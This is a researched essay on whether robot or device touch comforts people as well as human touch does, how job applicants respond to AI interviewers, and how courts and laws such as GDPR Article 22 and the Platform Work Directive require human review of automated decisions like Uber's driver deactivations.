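Some of the comfort of touch may come from nerve fibres in the skin. Hairy skin, such as that on the forearm, contains slow fibres that respond most to gentle stroking, at a few centimetres a second and at about skin temperature. Many researchers think these fibres signal that a touch is pleasant, while faster ones signal where it is. The slow fibres are scarce in the palm, so they probably explain the comfort of having an arm stroked better than the comfort of having a hand held.

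Pressure can also dull pain by interfering with pain signals entering the spinal cord, which is why people rub a bumped elbow. This works best close to the injury, so it can't easily explain why holding a hand would help with pain in the other arm.

Warmth and closeness may matter because they show that someone is there. According to *Toward a radically embodied neuroscience of attachment and relationships*, hand-holding experiments have not found extra activity in the brain regions that control emotion. One explanation is that people with company don't have to work at staying calm, because the same threat seems smaller to them.

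Touch can also carry a message. In laboratory studies described in *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, people could recognise sympathy, love and gratitude from a brief touch on the arm. Nurses in another study said that holding a patient's hand can invite the patient to talk.

A 2009 experiment by Sarah Master and colleagues suggests that the message matters a lot. They applied painful heat to 25 women who had been with their boyfriends for more than six months. In some trials, according to Scientific American's *Who says love hurts?*, each woman held a squeeze ball, a male stranger's hand, or the hand of her boyfriend, who sat behind a curtain. In others she looked at photographs. The boyfriend's hand reduced pain more than the stranger's did, but the article reports that his photograph worked just as well as his hand. A photograph has no warmth and exerts no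 pressure, so much of the relief must have come from thinking of him.

### What 137 studies of touch found

Most research on touch concerns massage, not hand-holding. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. Of these, 52 were about newborns and 85 were about older children and adults, whom the researchers grouped as "adults". A typical adult had four 20-minute sessions.

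The researchers expressed the benefits as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the averages of two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A standard deviation measures how much people vary. If *g* is 0.5, touch moved the average person by half a standard deviation.

It is easier to picture *g* as a contest between two people. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and pick one treated and one untreated person at random. The treated person's lead is *g* on average. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, because the variation of both people counts. The chance that the treated person does better is therefore

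$$P(\text{treated does better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A useless treatment gives 50%. The table applies the formula to Packheiser and colleagues' results for adults.

| Outcomes | Source of the touch | *g* (95% confidence interval) | Chance that a treated person does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, such as blood pressure | Person | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | 64% |
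| Physical | Object or robot | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) | 65% |
| Mental, such as anxiety | Person | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) | 66% |
| Mental | Object or robot | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) | 59% |

Objects and robots did about as well as people on physical outcomes, but the interval is wide, so they could be much better or worse. On mental outcomes they did worse by 0.24 standard deviations. If that estimate is right, someone touched by a person would feel better than someone touched by an object or robot about 57% of the time.

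There are several reasons to treat this result with caution. Only 14 of the 85 adult studies used an object or a robot, and the analysis pools all the devices, so the average may not describe any one of them. The analysis also compares results across studies, which may have had different kinds of participants. Patients got more mental benefit from touch than healthy people did, by 0.25, so if the device studies happened to use more healthy volunteers, that alone could produce part of the gap. Packheiser and colleagues warn that the gap only just reached statistical significance and that they ran many tests.

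Other problems affect the whole field. People know whether somebody is massaging them, so their expectations may account for some of the benefit. Small studies reported larger benefits than big ones, which suggests that researchers left some disappointing results unpublished. Researchers measured almost all the outcomes soon after the touch, so the results don't show whether the benefits last.

Adults benefited about equally from the touch of partners, relatives and friends (*g* = 0.51) and that of health professionals (0.50). In the experiments with a scanner, by contrast, a partner's hand helped and a stranger's did little. A massage therapist may also be a stranger, but has training and an obvious reason to touch someone, which the man beside the scanner lacked. Adults may need to understand why someone is touching them more than they need to know the person. Newborns benefited more from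 their parents' touch (0.69) than from that of staff (0.39).

Packheiser and colleagues suspected that devices fell short because they lack skin. To check, they compared human touch with and without skin contact. Skin contact added 0.41 to the mental benefit, but the confidence interval ran from zero to 0.82 and the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055). The comparison was weak because few of the human studies lacked skin contact.

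### A robot seal and a hand-held cushion

PARO is a furry robot shaped like a baby seal, developed in Japan and used mainly with people who have dementia. It weighs about two and a half kilograms. When someone strokes it, it moves its tail, opens and closes its eyes, and makes sounds like a real seal pup.

Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek (2020), in *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, tested whether the robot can relieve pain. They applied heat to one forearm of 83 healthy young adults, who rated the pain from 0 to 10. Sixty-three of them met PARO and the other 20 did not. With strong heat, ratings in the PARO group fell from 5.1 at the start to 4.1 when PARO was in the room and 3.1 when participants touched it.

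The people who never met PARO also reported less pain when the strong heat was repeated, by 1.4 points the second time and 0.9 the third. PARO's presence alone therefore reduced pain no more than repetition did. Touching PARO seems to have reduced it by a little under one additional point.

Oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, fell by about a fifth in the saliva of participants who met PARO and stayed the same in those who didn't. This doesn't fit the popular account of touch, in which contact releases oxytocin. Geva and her co-authors suggest that oxytocin also rises with stress, and that it fell because PARO had calmed people.

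PARO might help because it is soft or because it responds. Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Interaction Matters*, gave 30 people a working PARO and another 30 a PARO that was switched off, without telling the second group that it was a robot. Mild pain fell by 1.3 points with the working robot and by only 0.2 with the inactive one. Strong pain fell about equally with both. They concluded that some of the relief comes from the interaction, which is reasonable for mild pain. But no group went without a PARO, and strong pain had fallen with repetition in the earlier experiment, so the relief from strong pain may have had little to do with PARO.

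A second device produced a different result. *A wearable soft robot that can alleviate the pain and fear of the wearer* (Yim, Noguchi and Tanaka, 2022) tested a furry cushion that fits in the hand and contains small airbags. For some of the 66 participants, the cushion squeezed back when they squeezed it, while for others it squeezed at random or not at all. Participants rated their pain only 3.6 points out of 100 lower when they wore the cushion, and how it behaved made no detectable difference. People may simply like having something soft to grip when they are in pain.

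### Trials in care homes and hospitals

The responses of healthy students who hold a robot for a few minutes are a poor basis for predicting how lonely or ill people will respond over weeks. *Development of Mind–Body Interventions for the Emergency Department* cites a 2023 review of 12 randomised PARO trials with 1,461 participants. The review found small improvements in anxiety, agitation and depression among older people with dementia.

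A broader and more recent review, Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), is less encouraging. It found 34 randomised trials of PARO and other social robots, including humanoid ones for children. Of the seven outcomes pooled, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly (*g* = 0.44), and in most cases removing a single study made that result non-significant. For stress and pain, *g* was 0.53, but the confidence interval ran from −0.48 to 1.53, which is compatible with anything from moderate harm to a very large benefit. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low and advised against routine use for now.

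Many of these robots talk more than they touch, so the review doesn't isolate the effect of touch. It does show that the better laboratory results are a poor guide to the effects in a care home. Kim and Jeon also calculated the range of effects to expect in a new setting, and for all seven outcomes that range included the possibility of no benefit.

Facilities often want a robot that doesn't take up staff time. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tried this with PARO in six Japanese group homes. Staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, announced "PARO is here", and left residents to interact with it on their own. Some homes did this once a week for a month and others three times a week.

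The analysis covered 85 residents. Their symptoms improved more in the homes with three sessions, but the difference was not significant. The burden that staff reported fell significantly more in those homes. However, the staff who reported it knew how often PARO had been used, the two groups differed at the start, and the pandemic ended the trial early. There was no group without PARO, and one of the researchers, Takanori Shibata, invented PARO.

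The reduced burden on staff may be real and useful even if PARO comforts nobody, because staff can do other things while residents are occupied. A home would gain something from the robot if staff spent that time holding residents' hands, but residents would probably lose some human touch if the home cut a shift instead.

### Robots that hug

Hugging is harder to automate than stroking, because the machine has to put its arms around someone without hurting or trapping them. In 2021 Alexis Block, Katherine Kuchenbecker and colleagues proposed six rules for a hugging robot. It should be soft, warm and about the size of a person. It should also detect when someone approaches, adjust its embrace to their body, and reliably let go when they want it to.

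Some of these rules concern materials, and Block and Kuchenbecker had earlier found that people preferred soft, warm robot hugs to hard, cold ones. But the rules were designed to help people enjoy a hug in a laboratory, which is different from making them less anxious or depressed afterwards.

A robot's physical warmth can also backfire. *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched a horror film beside a small humanoid robot. Those who held its warmed hand trusted it more and felt more friendship towards it than those who held a cold hand or none. They were also more afraid of it than people who didn't hold its hand, perhaps because a hand that feels almost human makes people unsure what the robot is.

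The timing of the release also matters because people differ in how long they want to be hugged. *A HUG taxonomy of humans with potential in human–robot hugs* reports that people generally prefer long hugs to short ones. A robot set to hug everyone for longer would please the average person but hold some people against their will. It can avoid this by letting go on demand.

### When the robot touches first

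People who stroke PARO choose to do so, but when a robot reaches for a patient's arm, the patient may not have consented. The patient's reaction depends heavily on why they think the robot is touching them.

Tiffany Chen and her colleagues had a robot wipe the forearms of people lying in a hospital bed. The robot made the same movement every time, but it told some people that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. People liked the touch better when they thought it was for cleaning. This is a problem for robots designed to pat patients' arms, because patients may accept a machine's help with washing but find being comforted by one out of place.

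They also reacted worse when the robot warned them before touching them. Hoffmann and Krämer contrast this with a later experiment in which people felt safer and more comfortable when a humanoid robot announced its touch. Even if warnings make people tense, that is no reason to leave them out. A warning such as "I am going to rub your arm" doesn't give the patient a chance to refuse, but a robot could ask instead.

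People with dementia may not be able to give informed consent. In Inoue and colleagues' trial of PARO, a robotic seal, relatives consented on residents' behalf, and staff also asked the residents where possible. Staff watched how each resident reacted to PARO and left out anyone who showed an aversion to it. They should keep watching after the trial starts, since a resident who enjoys PARO one day may push it away another day. Some residents may also take PARO for a live animal, which raises the same worry about deception as an unlabelled chatbot.

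Touch can also make people more compliant, an effect psychologists call the "Midas touch". Waitresses who briefly touch customers get bigger tips, and people are more willing to sign a petition if the person asking touches them. To test whether a robot's touch has the same effect, Hoffmann and Krämer had 48 students talk to a small humanoid robot that acted as a counsellor and touched some students' hands. The students it touched were more likely to do what it asked, and they felt better afterwards.

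The touch apparently influenced those students without making them rate the robot any more favourably than the others did. Such influence may be hard for people to notice and resist. The sample was small, and other researchers found that a robot's touch didn't affect people's bodily arousal or their opinion of the robot. But a company wouldn't need a large effect to profit from a robot that pats shoppers on the arm, or one that comforts a care-home resident and then recommends a more expensive service. Human salespeople do this too, but a company can't control exactly when all of them touch customers and test which timing sells most, as it could with robots.

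### Whether better materials would close the gap

If devices comfort people less because they are cold, stiff or covered in fur, engineers can probably fix the problem. The near-significant result for skin contact and the preference for soft, warm hugs both support this explanation. Packheiser and colleagues recommend more work on synthetic skin, though they also think robots need to form closer relationships with the people they touch.

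Other evidence suggests that the right material isn't enough to make touch comforting. The husband's hand and the stranger's had different effects, though they were made of the same material. A boyfriend's photograph relieved pain without any touch, and people who thought a robot was cleaning them liked its touch better than people who thought it was comforting them. In Kraus, Frick and colleagues' *Soothing the emotional brain* (2019), holding a partner's hand comforted people while they looked at a picture of someone close to them who had died. The hand presumably comforted them partly because the partner knew about the loss.

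An experiment could separate these explanations without lying to anyone. Patients awaiting a painful procedure would put one hand through a curtain and receive one of five things:

1. A nurse's bare hand.
2. The nurse's hand in a soft, warm glove.
3. A soft, warm device that the nurse squeezes by remote control from the other side.
4. The same device, run by software that replays squeezes nurses made for earlier patients.
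5. Nothing.

The researchers would tell every patient truthfully what was behind the curtain. Comparing the bare hand with the glove would show how much skin matters. The two versions of the device would feel the same, so any difference in their effect would come from knowing that a nurse was squeezing. Researchers have already found that labels of this kind change how people respond to written sympathy, but a patient in pain may care either more or less about who is there.

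The experiment would have to be much larger than the ones so far. It would need about 270 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.24, whereas Geva and colleagues had 30 in each. If the same people tried both versions on different days, about 140 might be enough, assuming their scores on the two days were moderately correlated. *The Potential of a Robot Presence in Close Relationship to Influence Human Responses to Experimental Pain*, a 2025 experiment at Osaka University, used this kind of design, exposing each participant to painful heat both with a robot and without one.

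If patients did equally well with both versions of the device, robots might need only better materials. If they did better when a nurse was squeezing, even perfect artificial skin would not make a robot as comforting as a nurse, and a hospital would do better to give nurses time to hold hands. But for a patient who has no visitors and whose nurses are busy, the choice may be between the software and nothing. The fifth condition matters most for her, and a device could be worth having even if it comforted her less than a nurse would.

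## When people prefer the machine: job interviews by AI

In a large hiring experiment, most applicants who could choose between a human interviewer and an AI chose the AI. They had an alternative, unlike a patient with no visitors, who may accept a comforting device because nobody else is there. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran the experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month.

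Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 13,557 of the eligible applications to a human recruiter, 40,103 to an AI that spoke by phone, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Both interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, such as work experience and career goals, and allowed follow-up questions. At the start of each call the AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would evaluate the interview and make the decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter with the recording, the transcript and the test scores decided whether to offer a job.

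| Share of all applications that led to | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Starting the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still working there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group therefore had 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to guess the results, 48% predicted that fewer of the AI's interviewees would stay and only 13% predicted that more would.

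Among people who started work, about 82% in both groups were still there a month later, so the AI's advantage arose before the first day, because more applicants got offers and more of those who accepted completed the final checks and training. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

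### Who chose the AI

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains part of this, since the AI could interview them at any hour. The AI also phoned people who hadn't answered the invitation, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, and some of them may have picked the AI because they were already talking to it.

Among applicants who had to tell a recruiter their choice in person at a recruitment centre, 69% still chose the AI. Even among survey respondents who thought AI would be bad for them at work, 65% chose the AI. People looking for sympathy, by contrast, chose a human somewhat more often than an AI.

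Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on tests than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 compared with 3.37 out of 6 on the language test. They may have expected a person to be harder on them, but the experiment didn't test this.

Employers could also hold the choice against applicants, even those who pick the AI because they fear being judged. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment's data. If an employer knows that weaker applicants tend to choose the AI, it can treat that choice as a bad sign. In the model, weaker applicants then do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

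Applicants who answered a survey rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair and stressful, though they found the AI less natural. They rated their likelihood of recommending the firm to a friend at an average of 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. About 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the human group. This difference is encouraging but rests on few people, because only 14% of those invited completed the survey and only 22 in the human group reported discrimination. Some of those who reported it in the AI group may have been thinking of the recruiter who made the decision.

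About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it, and another 7% ended because the system failed.

### Why the interviews went differently

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected more of the information that recruiters use. In the transcripts, the AI covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, but only a quarter of the recruiters' did. Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI, and in the human interviews, applicants who had more back-and-forth were more likely to get an offer.

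In the revised paper they call the AI's advantage "controlled variance". When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the difference between two applicants' scores is really a difference between their interviewers. Write an applicant's score as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is her quality and $e$ is whatever the interviewer happened to add or miss. If the two are unrelated, the share of the variation in scores that reflects the applicants is

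$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the variation comes from the interviewers. An AI that halves $\operatorname{Var}(e)$ by interviewing more consistently would then raise the applicants' share from a half to two-thirds.

However, the recruiters didn't act as if the AI's interviews were more informative. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points after a human interview, but by only 4.4 points after an AI interview, where recruiters relied more on the language test. They may have trusted their own impressions too much, but their behaviour doesn't fit well with the theory that better information led to more offers.

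It may also have mattered that the AI ended fewer interviews early. Recruiters ended about a quarter of theirs early because the applicant didn't seem to meet some requirement, compared with about 7% for the AI. Many of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, for example because they lived too far away, but others might have done better with ten more minutes. A recruiter with a queue of calls has a reason to give up on someone who starts badly, whereas the AI had no queue. The scores fit this explanation, because fewer applicants got the lowest score after an AI interview but no more got the highest.

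Applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel count this in the AI's favour, since applicants who asked human recruiters more questions got fewer offers. But an interview is also an applicant's chance to find out about the job, and one who asks fewer questions may know less about the shifts and targets when she accepts.

### A listener who can judge

A person who can sympathise with an embarrassing answer can also think less of whoever gave it. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested whether people are more at ease when they believe nobody is listening. They recruited 239 adults to talk to a virtual woman on a screen. She asked about things such as how well they slept, and she nodded and sometimes said she was sorry to hear what they told her.

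The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled her. They told the others that a colleague in another room controlled her like a puppet and could see and hear them. Software controlled her in some sessions and hidden operators did in others, regardless of what the participants believed.

People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged. They also tried less to make a good impression, by 0.37 standard deviations. Who was really in control made no difference to either result. This is a label effect like the one for sympathetic messages, but here the label favors the machine. One participant in the puppet group said of the listeners, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

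The evidence has weaknesses. The analysis left out at least 94 of the 239 participants, including those who didn't believe what they were told about who was in control. The analysis also relied on how people said they felt rather than on what they disclosed. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, where the team worked, a journal article by Lucas and colleagues on the same research added observations of the participants.

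Later studies have had mixed results. In *Digital confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, participants described their disclosures to a chatbot and to a human as equally intimate. They feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these differences may have cancelled out. *Replika in the Metaverse* cites a study in which 98 people benefited as much from confiding in a chatbot as in a person. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a small study that found the opposite of Gratch and colleagues' result.

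The topic may explain some of the disagreement, since people with nothing to hide gain little from a listener who can't judge them. *Better Data from AI Users* summarises a 2016 study in which people preferred an on-screen character for more sensitive questions and a human for less sensitive ones. Gratch and colleagues also cite a review of older research in which people disclosed more to computers than in traditional interviews and questionnaires, especially about things that were illegal, unethical or shameful.

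Being unobserved can also make people put less effort into their answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 people interviewed by an AI felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching. But some gave shallower answers because they didn't have to keep a human listener interested. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% of 66 participants felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher. But 38% leaned towards a human and 20% towards the AI on a comparison question that the researchers considered ambiguous.

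The job applicants in the Philippines knew that a recruiter would hear the recording and judge them later, but they may still have been relieved that nobody was judging them during the interview. In a survey method that Gratch and colleagues describe, people write their answer to an interviewer's question on a sheet and seal it in an envelope. They answer more honestly than they would aloud, although they know that someone will read the sheet later. Still, applicants found the AI's interviews about as stressful as the recruiters', so relief from judgment is probably not the main reason that so many chose the AI.

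### Listeners who tire

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, offer evidence on how human attention can disadvantage an applicant. They advertised real American jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators, and had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews.

The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and so did their accuracy in predicting an applicant's later career. Recruiters also tended to let the first answer influence their scores for the rest. The AI's scores showed neither pattern, and they were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting outcomes such as who would find a job within a year.

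The AI rated women 0.25 standard deviations above men. The recruiters rated women 0.11 below men, a gap small enough to be chance. These ratings don't prove that the recruiters discriminated, because they saw or heard the applicants while the AI had only a transcript, and the AI may have favoured women for reasons unrelated to the job. Still, an applicant isn't irrational to worry that a tired or prejudiced listener will mark her down.

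### Interviews that applicants abandon

Avery and colleagues also found that automation can put applicants off. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those asked to record answers on a website, without a live interviewer, only 40% finished. Well-qualified applicants dropped out too, and women were about five percentage points less likely to finish than men.

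A recorded interview takes more effort than a click, so the fairer comparison is with applicants invited to a live video call with a human. Only 94 applicants were in this group, and 68% of them took part. In a separate survey, people rated the recorded format 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and the live call 7.8. They also thought that an employer using recordings would invite more applicants, so each would have a smaller chance of success.

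The applicants had little objection to AI itself. Telling them that an AI, not a person, would score their recording lowered completion by only three percentage points, which could be chance. They seem to have minded talking with nobody responding. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) mentions a lack of two-way conversation as a possible reason why automated interviews affected applicants' sense of control, of having company and of fairness in studies from 2019 and 2020.

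This would explain why applicants said less to a machine in some research but more in Jabarian and Henkel's. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) attributes applicants' short answers and blank faces largely to stress, uncertainty and getting no reaction. The AI in the Philippines responded to what applicants said and asked follow-up questions.

Applicants may still be put off by an AI interviewer that can hold a conversation. In *Better Together* (2025), an employer invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview with follow-up questions, and 1,108 completed it. No group was invited to a human interview, so it is unclear how many would have dropped out anyway. Applicants may also object to what a machine looks for. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) cites research in which candidates felt unjustly treated by software that tried to read their emotions on video.

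### What the applicant gives up

The call-centre applicants had little to lose by choosing the AI. The alternative was a stranger who would spend ten to 20 minutes asking a list of questions, often by phone. The recruiter wasn't going to be their boss, and few people expect sympathy from a screening call. The applicants could also apply to several recruitment firms at once, so one bad interview wouldn't ruin their chances of finding work. Jabarian himself thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

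Someone interviewing for a senior post would lose more by talking to a machine, because she would want to meet the people she might work with and see how they treat her. An applicant with an unusual history might want a person who can be persuaded to overlook it. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people rated an AI interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, but rated it lower on compassion. Such an interviewer suits someone who mainly wants the same chance as everyone else, but not someone who needs an exception.

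Choosing an AI interviewer is also different from choosing an AI to decide. An interviewer collects facts and impressions, and whoever decides can partly make up for a bad interview by listening carefully to the recording. A rejection is final unless somebody can reverse it. The applicants in the Philippines spent a quarter of an hour with an AI interviewer, but a human still judged them. People seem to value that human judgment even when they are happy to do without a human interviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two 2026 studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the employer if a human manager then reviewed the rejection.

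In these interviews the machine listened and the recruiter was supposed to do the thinking, whereas the Montreal arbitrator listened to the parties himself and let a machine supply his reasons. Unless recruiters listen to the recordings, the arrangement violates the maxim that whoever decides must hear. Listening takes time, and among people hired after applying online, recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after interviewing the applicant themselves. A firm with such a backlog will be tempted to let the AI score the interviews as well, and applicants who chose to be interviewed by the AI would then also be judged by it.

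## A person who must sign: dismissals and the laws that require human review

A company can let software judge people and have an employee approve the results, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much such an employee must do. Four drivers had sued after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They couldn't get work through Uber without an account, so they had in effect lost their jobs.

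Uber told the court that humans had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to spot possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that the two had to agree before closing an account. In its protocols, Uber also instructed them to examine facts besides the software's findings.

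The first court accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023), so the decisions legally counted as made by software alone.

The reviewers worked in Krakow and had never contacted these three drivers. Uber didn't explain how the reviewers influenced the outcome, and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's complaint that their qualifications and knowledge were unclear. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were no examples of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then taking the conversation into account in its decision.

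The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

The interview probably mattered as evidence that a person had been involved. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that under European guidelines a review counts if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who only reads the trip records could meet that standard, provided the company can show that she really considers them. An interview was good evidence of human involvement in 2023, but it is weaker evidence now that an AI can hold one, as it did with the job applicants in the Philippines.

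The court ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the three drivers. That October a lower court found that Uber had still not done so for two of them. Uber had sent only more details of the human review, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. The penalty was €4,000 a day and had reached €584,000.

Two linked rulings dealt with requests for information made by drivers for Uber and its rival Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court counted as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring how likely they are to commit fraud. A single fare hardly matters to a driver, but the court pointed out that Uber's pricing applies to every trip and so determines what she earns.

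### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other suspended and closed accounts. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software, with no human involvement, had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently closed some accounts for low ratings. The earlier dispute, by contrast, was about reviewers who did too little.

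Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, says the violations took place between 2018 and 2022 and have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

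Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The order matters because a driver who gets her account back after a week has still lost a week's income. If passengers are in danger, a company may have good reason to suspend someone at once and review the case later that day. It has much less reason to do so over low ratings, which build up over many trips.

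Uber also faces a Dutch class action over pay. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, alleges that Uber's software decides which trips drivers get and what they earn, with no human involved. The foundation also alleges that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data were earning less per hour as a result, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, based on a preliminary estimate by its experts.

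Nobody could approve each fare while a passenger waits, but a person could review a month of a driver's trips to find out why her pay had fallen, and could change the pricing rule if that was the cause.

### What the laws ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* describes these safeguards.

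Article 22 therefore requires a human check, either before the decision or on request afterwards. It also requires a chance to reply, but not a conversation, so a web form could be enough. The duty to give reasons comes from the GDPR's rules on information, as in CK's case.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital law. The article currently starts from a person's right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software. The proposed version would instead list the situations in which companies may make such decisions. It also says that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Uber could then argue more easily that it needs to deactivate drivers automatically, although drivers could still ask for a human to review the decision afterwards.

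Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of Britain's version of the GDPR have allowed most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits where the software uses sensitive data such as health records. The company has to tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. A decision counts as fully automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. Like Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the British rules require a check and a chance to reply, but not a conversation with the person.

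Drivers get more protection from the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for the decision and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts with the worker. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have training and the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

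California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It targets employers that discipline or dismiss workers based on software output alone. An earlier bill, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have required employers that relied mainly on software to have a human reviewer look at other relevant information, such as personnel files, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. This review would have demanded more than a signature, but the reviewer could have completed it without speaking to the worker.

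None of these laws requires sympathy. A law can require a company to offer a phone call, but it is hard to see how one could make the employee on the line care about the driver.

### Why reviewers often fail

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from software, reject good advice, and find it hard to tell the two apart.

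Some reviewers hardly ever overrule the software. Poland once used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, attributed this partly to a lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors.

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign off on refusals that software had prepared. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That isn't long enough to open a file, though Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine tests and that patients had already received the care in question.

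Other reviewers overrule the software in the wrong cases. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges who were given risk scores for defendants awaiting trial were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white one with a similar score. Whatever faults the software had, the judges' decisions to overrule it added a racial inequality.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies make it easier to adopt bad software. An agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, it can blame the clerk who signed. He proposes that agencies be required to first produce evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then submit both to public review. Uber's two reviewers in Krakow would have been easy to test this way, for instance by slipping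 some innocent drivers' files into their queue.

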